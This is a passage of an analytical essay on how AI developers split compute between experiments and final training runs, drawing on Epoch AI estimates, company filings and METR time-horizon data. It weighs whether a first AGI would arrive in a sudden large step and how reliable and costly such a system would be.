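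Forecast accuracy also depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest runs in Marin's series. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla equation was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A newer method had an average error of 0.009, but its developers applied it after the results were known. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) predicts how larger models from another series would score on a language test. The error was 22 percent with the unavoidable loss left out and 6 percent with it included.

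Errors also grow as a scaling law is extrapolated further. If its exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 2 percent for a run ten times as large and 7 percent for a run a thousand times as large. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent sets of 128 small runs. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged when extrapolated far beyond it, mainly because the estimates of the unavoidable loss varied. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar decline in accuracy for the Chinchilla equation on the original Chinchilla data.

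A developer can also predict the rest of a large run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on 682 real runs, giving them the first 20 percent of each. It measured how much each forecaster reduced the error compared with assuming that the curve would stay flat. On smooth loss curves, the best language model reduced the error by 66 percent, slightly more than the best conventional method. On the reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model reduced it by 43 percent, and the best conventional method in the main comparison by only 13 percent. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

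Pretraining is now fairly predictable, but the reinforcement learning that makes up much of post-training is less so. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that reinforcement learning still has no widely accepted public scaling law. A model's loss also only partly predicts its abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. They expect models with equal loss to have similar abilities only if the training data stays the same. A developer could therefore forecast its next model's loss almost perfectly without knowing whether the model would be an AGI.

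### When small runs mislead

Some methods work at one scale and fail at another, and a developer that trusts the wrong experiment can waste a great deal of compute. A scaling law published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use most of it for a bigger model and train on only 1.8 times as much data. Kaplan's team had relied on smaller models than Hoffmann's team later used, and had not adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run. Developers followed their advice for about two years. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from that period, had the same compute budget as Chinchilla but performed clearly worse. According to the corrected law, a run that balanced model size and data well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

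A bug can also stay hidden until a run is large. For example, it may leak a little information about the next word, which the model is supposed to predict for itself. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a small model often can't exploit the leak, so its results look normal, but a large model learns to depend on it and then collapses for no obvious reason.

Other comparisons remain ambiguous even after careful work. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a standard component in language models of up to 134 million parameters. One position worked better at every size they tried. But when they extrapolated to much larger models, the predicted winner depended on whether they assumed that both positions had the same unavoidable loss, so only a larger run could settle which was better.

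Developers therefore test their plans before the final run, in what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs". Suppose such a test costs a tenth as much as the final run and catches half of all failures. It pays for itself if the final run would otherwise have more than a 20 percent chance of failing. The threshold is lower if a failure would also delay the developer by months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that leading companies may be cautious because a failed idea wastes far more money in a huge run than in a small one. Concentrating compute would then make each step larger but more conventional in design. A radical new method, which might cause a discontinuity, would be more likely to be tried first in a smaller run.

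### How much experimentation pays

Each experiment takes compute away from the final run, so it has to improve that run enough to make up for the loss. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute for its next model and gives a share *s* to experiments. If the findings multiply the efficiency of training by *m*, the final run has (1 − *s*) × *m* times the effective compute it would have had without experiments. Within one generation of models, the experiments are worthwhile only if *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*). A developer that uses half its compute for experiments must more than double its training efficiency, and one that uses 90 percent must improve it more than tenfold.

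Few developers could meet the tenfold condition. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that released one model a year and used 90 percent of its compute for experiments would train its first model with only 0.3 times the effective compute of a rival that did no research. But the improvements accumulate, so its second model would have 0.9 times the rival's effective compute and its third 2.7 times.

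In general, model number *k* breaks even if each round of experiments multiplies efficiency by at least (1 − *s*)^(−1/*k*). The table lists this minimum gain per round.

| Share spent on experiments | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 80 percent | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 90 percent | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

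A company that expects to make many more models can sensibly use a small share of its compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its compute this way in 2024.

The break-even only compares running experiments with running none, and the best share may be lower. Suppose that each doubling of experimental compute raises *m* by 41 percent. A developer that cares only about its next model should spend a third of its compute on experiments. If it cares only about its fourth model and uses the same share throughout, it should spend two-thirds. Even this developer would choose 90 percent only if experiments improved efficiency faster than assumed here or also served another purpose, such as preventing failures.

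Competitors also affect the calculation, because a rival that does no research can copy the findings of a company that does. Epoch AI notes that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. If findings spread quickly, the company that did the research has an advantage in only one or two generations of models, and the required gain is close to the figures on the left of the table. Copying still takes time, because the rival has to work out the method and carry out its own training run.

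### Reusing a base model

Developers can build many products on one *base model*, a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at roughly $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. At those prices, ten differently post-trained models would cost $220 million if they shared a base, and about $2 billion if the developer pretrained a new base for each. Reuse therefore gives developers a good reason to spend heavily on one excellent base model and to avoid pretraining a new one for every release.

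Post-training became much more valuable in late 2024, when researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies between benchmarks. In the GPT-4.5 example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would reach the performance that would otherwise cost $202 million.

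These techniques also help explain why OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. The company could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on larger models cost more and take longer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute or data to do this well while competitors were taking its customers. Until a new method works reliably, a developer has good reason to use it on a smaller model.

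The savings from reuse shrink as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of the cost of pretraining would match it in eight months. If each stage cost $200 million, ten models that share a base would cost $2.2 billion, compared with $4 billion if each were pretrained separately, a saving of 45 percent.

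A developer can also use a finished model to train cheaper ones through *distillation*, in which a smaller model is trained on the larger model's answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI reports that this kind of distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla. A large, expensive first AGI might therefore have cheaper successors fairly soon, although they would probably lack some of its abilities.

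### Margin and readiness under different allocations

A developer that used almost all its compute on one final run would probably take a large step in capability. It might also have little left to find and repair faults, so its first AGI could have a large margin and low readiness.

If the developer put most of its compute into experiments instead, it would understand its methods better and could work on reliability and cost before the final run. Its trial runs would also give some warning, but only if they were large enough. At the 12-fold growth rate, a trial with a tenth of the final run's compute is about 11 months behind it, or roughly 14 index points. Such a trial could fall well short of AGI just before the final run went well past it. The developer would also need to post-train the trial model before testing it, since its reasoning ability might not show up without that training.

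The break-even also suggests that this developer would want to enlarge its final run suddenly if its leaders believed that the next model would be an AGI and that being first mattered more than anything afterwards. Experiments that take 90 percent of the compute are useful mainly for later models, which the leaders would then have much less reason to invest in. Moving all the experimental compute into the final run would make it ten times larger. A complete shift is unlikely, because the risk of an expensive failure is a reason to keep some tests. But even a partial shift would suddenly enlarge the run expected to produce an AGI, which is when anyone relying on small steps would need them most.

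A developer that keeps post-training the same base model will usually take smaller steps. Repairs take little compute as long as post-training uses much less than pretraining, and customers may already be using earlier versions. The first AGI from this process would probably be fairly ready and only slightly above the threshold.

The exception is a new post-training method that suddenly makes an old base model much more capable. OpenAI's o1 scored about 13 points more on the index than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI achieved a gain equal to most of a year's progress at the recent pace without training a new base model. A developer could therefore test a base model thoroughly, find that it is not an AGI, and still turn it into one a few months later with a comparatively small training run.

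## How developers have divided their compute in practice

A developer that wants to enlarge its final training run without buying more chips has to take them from its other work. How large a sudden step can be therefore depends on how much compute that other work uses, which AI companies rarely publish. The best estimates cover OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, the runs that produced released models accounted for less than a quarter of spending on development compute.

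| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Development compute | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6 percent | 22.6 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

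Denain and Wu shift the release dates by a quarter when comparing the three companies, because a developer pays for most of a model's training some months before its release.

### Where the figures come from

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports about documents that investors received in September 2024, so the figures include a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the development total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs took about 7 percent of it.

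GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated its cost from evidence about the cluster that trained it, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges is about 63,000 chips for four months at a little over $2 an hour, or roughly $390 million, which is four-fifths of the implied total. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million. In a note to the same article, however, it expects a cost only slightly below that of training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was about $500 million. The costs of OpenAI's other models are harder to estimate. For the video model Sora Turbo, the estimated number of operations covers a hundredfold range.

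MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their development compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each company's final runs took, and converted them into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, usually 9.89 × 10^14 in these estimates. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. A run of 10^24 operations at 25 percent utilisation needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35 percent utilisation in pretraining and prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

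Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the run generating its attempts. The article assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for this stage, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of about three, and the estimated cost would differ by the same factor.

Denain and Wu simulated these uncertainties 50,000 times, using the same price and pretraining utilisation for every model in each simulation. That is sensible if prices depend on the market, but it means errors don't cancel out across models. If chips cost more than Denain and Wu assumed, every model was more expensive.

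MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training probably cost about $18 million (90 percent interval: $5 million to $51 million). Denain and Wu call this about 40 percent of MiniMax's final training compute, but it is more than half of the $32 million that the 22.6 percent share implies. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent (interval: 6.4 to 23.5 percent). That figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments that led to them in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the development compute, final runs took about 18 percent of the compute not used for Hailuo.

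The totals may also be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the share spent on final runs was below 22.6 percent. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from other companies, so any development work on its own hardware would also lower its share for final runs.

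These errors are too large to support fine comparisons. Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spends a share close to OpenAI's. None of the corrections above would change the more basic finding that final runs account for less than half of the spending.

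### What the remainder contains

The shares measure spending, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same number of operations. Chips that run experiments are often idle while staff fix a bug or prepare the next job. If final runs take 10 percent of spending at 30 percent utilisation, and everything else averages 15 percent utilisation, final runs account for about 18 percent of the operations. A large amount of reinforcement learning in the final runs would reduce the difference, because it also leaves much of a chip's speed unused.

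The remainder includes complete models that were never released, so it did not all go to small experiments. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion in 2024 would have paid for 11 more runs as expensive as GPT-4.5, or for 450,000 experiments at $10,000 each. Nobody outside the company can tell from the total what the actual mix was.

For the first AGI, how developers use the rest of their compute matters more than the exact percentage they spend on final runs. If a developer regularly trains large models that it doesn't release, its staff see systems between the public ones, and one of those could be the first AGI. If the rest of the compute goes to small experiments and data, the final run is the first of its size, and the step from the last tested system could be large. A 10 percent share for final runs is compatible with either case.

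It is uncertain which compute counts as part of a final training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's.

### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's development compute grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but its main release that year, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5's pretraining took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $150 million at 25 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. That is less than 2 percent of the year's development compute, though it leaves out post-training and OpenAI's other models.

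The reason was that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. At the old 100-to-1 ratio, tripling pretraining roughly triples the cost of the final run, while tripling post-training adds 2 percent.

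OpenAI was probably in too much of a hurry to try the same techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models had been better at programming for some time, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since at least November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt to build GPT-5. OpenAI may also have chosen a small model because it would be cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

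Other developers did much the same as OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started so small. If it rises from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute, the whole training run gets only 9 percent larger. The next tenfold increase makes it equal to pretraining compute and adds 82 percent to the total. Another tenfold increase would make the whole run 5.5 times as large. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that reinforcement learning compute, then growing perhaps tenfold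 every four months, could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year.

The growth in post-training compute has probably changed both the number and the size of runs. A developer had enough compute for dozens of post-training runs on one base model when each used a hundredth as much as pretraining, but has enough for only a few runs as large as pretraining. Low utilisation during reinforcement learning makes the change in spending even greater. If utilisation is 5 percent for reinforcement learning and 25 percent for pretraining, reinforcement learning costs five times as much for the same number of operations.

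The first AGI could therefore come from a very large reinforcement learning run that starts with an old base model. The developer would know how the base model behaved and could test many checkpoints during the run, but it would have less experience with runs of that length.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 confirm that it plans reinforcement learning in runs large enough to manage individually. When it paused some training that month, it separately held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It later restarted a large run while some smaller experimental ones were still on hold, giving the large run priority over at least part of its ordinary experimentation. A sudden increase in the size of training runs would require the same kind of choice.

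Developers mostly keep the size of their newest runs secret. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. On that trend, the largest run of July 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Growth may have slowed, but more likely developers had trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute used. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after learning how to scale post-training.

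Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Anthropic would provide better data. OpenAI has filed only a confidential prospectus and has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 26, 2026, is more useful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out how the company used its compute in the first half of 2026.

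| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of the total, at least | 52 percent | 66 percent |

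Anthropic does not separate final runs from the rest of its development work. A single run as expensive as Grok 4's would have accounted for about 8 percent of the $5.93 billion. The category also includes Anthropic staff's use of Claude, which is neither a training run nor an experiment in the usual sense. Such use is also growing quickly at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

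The prospectus also provides a check on estimates based on press reports, such as the 9.6 percent figure for OpenAI. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI had used such reports to estimate the company's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for development. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the actual total as $7.33 billion, so the estimate was only 7 percent too low. This suggests that press reports can give reasonable estimates of totals, but it doesn't test the estimated cost of final runs, the more speculative part of the OpenAI figure.

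### How much larger one run could become

A developer whose final runs take a tenth of its development compute may not be able to make one run ten times larger, even by moving all its chips to that run. The tenth is a share of a year's compute, and a run may last only a few months. A run that starts in May cannot use the compute that went to experiments in January.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If OpenAI spent its $5 billion development compute budget evenly over the year, it spent about $1.7 billion during the run, slightly more than four times what the run cost.

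The reserve looks even smaller when measured in chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it may have had around 210,000 in July 2024. OpenAI's spending suggests that it used about three-quarters of these for development. If it had put all of its development chips into the GPT-4.5 run, the run would have had about 155,000 chips instead of 63,000, or two and a half times as many.

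If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a run that is 2.5 to 4 times larger would add four to seven months of progress, or about six to eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the developer's ordinary step. The largest known gain between successive public releases from OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 was five to six points.

The reserve probably grew in 2025, when OpenAI added chips much faster than it enlarged its final runs. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for development that year and ended it with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 25 percent utilisation, half of those chips could repeat GPT-5's estimated pretraining in under four days. They could perform as many operations as Grok 4's training in about four weeks, and about ten times as many in 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run. At 5 percent utilisation,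 which is more realistic for reinforcement learning, even a run of Grok 4's size would take more than four months.

OpenAI may have already used much of this reserve for its 2026 models. Its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so using the reserve to make a training run four times larger would have the same effect as getting about a year of hardware growth early.

### What would limit the enlargement

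The first obstacle is that a developer's chips may not all be able to work on the same run. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and moves it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. But the pool contains Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, spread across many places. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for Anthropic at the end of 2025. A run confined to that campus could have used at most about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total.

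Even chips in one building can be poorly suited to training a model together. SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the mix of processor types was a key reason SpaceX no longer wanted to train there. But xAI had trained Grok 4 at Colossus a year earlier, so mixed hardware evidently doesn't rule out a very large run. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread over such chips, because generating attempts is the same kind of work as answering customers, which Anthropic leased the site to do.

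Serving customers and training models compete for the same chips. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it loses sales when it moves chips from customers to training. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier served customers, while Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day. A run that has its chips for only ten hours a day takes 2.4 times as long as one that has them all day. A developer that believed AGI was close could give training priority all day, but its customers would notice immediately.

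Taking the chips from research instead would stop the experiments that make a large run less likely to fail, and researchers would lose the coding agents they now depend on. The developer could tolerate this more easily for a few weeks than for eight months, because improvements for its next model would also stop.

A larger run needs more data as well as more chips. With four times the compute, a balanced pretraining run would train a model with about twice as many parameters on about twice as much data. The finished model would need roughly twice as much compute for each word it produced, so a larger margin could come with lower readiness. Epoch AI also names good pretraining data and suitable tasks for reinforcement learning as possible bottlenecks, and developers can't produce either just by reassigning processors. A developer that already had a large stock of unused data and tasks could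 enlarge a run much sooner than one that had to produce them first.

Renting more chips would avoid some of these trade-offs, at a price. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 about half of its compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term commitments. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The extra cost and $2.0 billion in charges for a donation programme helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

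The purchase also shows how much compute a rich company can get at short notice. Even if renting chips short-term cost twice as much per hour as GPT-4.5's chips did, $5.0 billion would pay for about six training runs of that size. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A buyer could outbid some of the other users, though the price of a chip-hour had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026.

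Long contracts can also bring sudden increases, because capacity arrives in large blocks. Under another agreement, Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. Three months at that rate would cost $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute cost for the third quarter.

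## What a newly trained model still lacks

More chips can make the first AGI more capable, but it might still be unfit for work because it fails too often, costs too much to run or lacks information about the company that wants to use it. Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a single test in July 1945 proved practical. The post forecasts that AGI will take years, and probably decades, to get from the first laboratory system to wide use, because cost, quality, reliability and adoption each have a long way to go. It dates from 2023, and developers have since closed some of these gaps much faster than it assumed.

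### Success half the time and most of the time

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate a user needs. The estimates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from a logistic curve fitted to each model's results on software tasks of different lengths. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

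On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR's figures for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The last two rows of the table extend both curves to success rates that METR doesn't report.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
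|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90 percent (extrapolated) | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99 percent (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 could complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 at a 50 percent success rate, but hardly longer ones at 80 percent. The extrapolated rows are calculated rather than measured. To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 50 percent estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

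A model with a 50 percent success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model several times and keeping the best answer would help only on the tasks with mixed results. But a user who learned which tasks it always gets right could rely on it for those.

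METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates, so higher reliability seems to come with time. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of nearly 11. If horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon should take about 14 months to reach Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon. Later models came close to it sooner. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and its estimates for strong models had become very noisy. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

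A more recent test measured consistency directly. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra attempted a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports five times, and got 62.5 percent of them right every time. Its average accuracy would be 62.5 percent if it always failed the other questions, and 91 percent if all the questions were equally hard for it.

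### Reliability in ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives success rates for the company's own research work, which is messier. In October, OpenAI's coding agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent.

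If METR's kind of curve also fits OpenAI's October rates, the agents had a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, but he first raises the success rates to allow for unclear or impossible tasks, so the exact match is partly luck. His figure for Google is nine minutes. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's.

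Part of that difference comes from the people used for comparison. METR times contractors who are new to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap to a factor of three or four, which is still large but about what one would expect if messy tasks are somewhat harder for models than clean ones.

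The rise since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The agents have improved more than the rates suggest if researchers now delegate harder work, but less if researchers have learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

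An unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time. A researcher who needs 30 minutes to check the result, and redoes the failures by hand, spends two and a half hours per task on average. If checking takes more than two hours, the researcher would finish sooner without the agent. In general, an agent saves time when checking takes less than the time the task takes by hand multiplied by the agent's success rate.

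TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that checking agents' work is a burden at OpenAI, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction. Yet when OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The first AGI could be similarly unreliable and still be extremely valuable to experts, but useless to customers who can't recognise a wrong answer.

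Outside tests on ordinary work give similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on thousands of automatically scored programming problems, but they have no automatic way to score whether an evaluation is worth running.

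### The falling price of a new capability

In 2023 Second Thoughts calculated that an AGI costing $1,000 an hour would take six years to reach $1 an hour. The calculation assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every nine months and that computing would keep getting cheaper at its recent rate. Together these trends would cut the cost of a given ability tenfold every two years.

The cost of matching GPT-6 Astra fell much faster than that. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. A threefold reduction took 11 weeks, compared with 11 months at the 2023 rates. OpenAI had cut its price per token by only 20 percent, so most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same,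 the new model used at most 42 percent as many.

GPT-6.2 Sol, which was designed for everyday work, outscored the September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's own test of such work at about a seventh of the cost.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which chose the tests and estimated the costs. The savings also varied by test, and on another one GPT-6.2 Astra produced only 22 percent fewer output tokens than its predecessor. The next 11 weeks may not bring another threefold reduction, because developers tend to find the easiest savings first. If they did keep up that pace, cutting the cost from $1,000 to $1 an hour would take about 16 months.

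Price can also differ greatly between models of similar ability. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5 percent of the cost per task, though Fable was running at its most expensive setting. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. If the first AGI comes from a developer that puts ability ahead of price, most customers may have to wait for a competitor's cheaper version.

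### Speed and the number of copies

Speed is probably the least serious shortcoming. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of computer use and needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75. Anthropic's customers can also pay twice the price to run Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

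The number of copies depends on how many chips each one needs. If the first AGI needed 1,000 H100s per copy, the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run 1,700 copies, provided the company used them for nothing else. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would raise that to 170,000. More copies help with work that can be divided, but they do little for a long task in which each step depends on the last, such as finding a bug that appears only after an engineer has fixed another one.

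People also have to check what the copies produce. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. The agents did about 46 hours of work per researcher each day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

By the same figures, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, or about $53 per agent-hour. The hourly estimate is crude because the spending is a median and the hours may be an average. But it suggests that for research at a rich company, the shortage of reliable output already matters more than the price.

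### Tools and memory around the model

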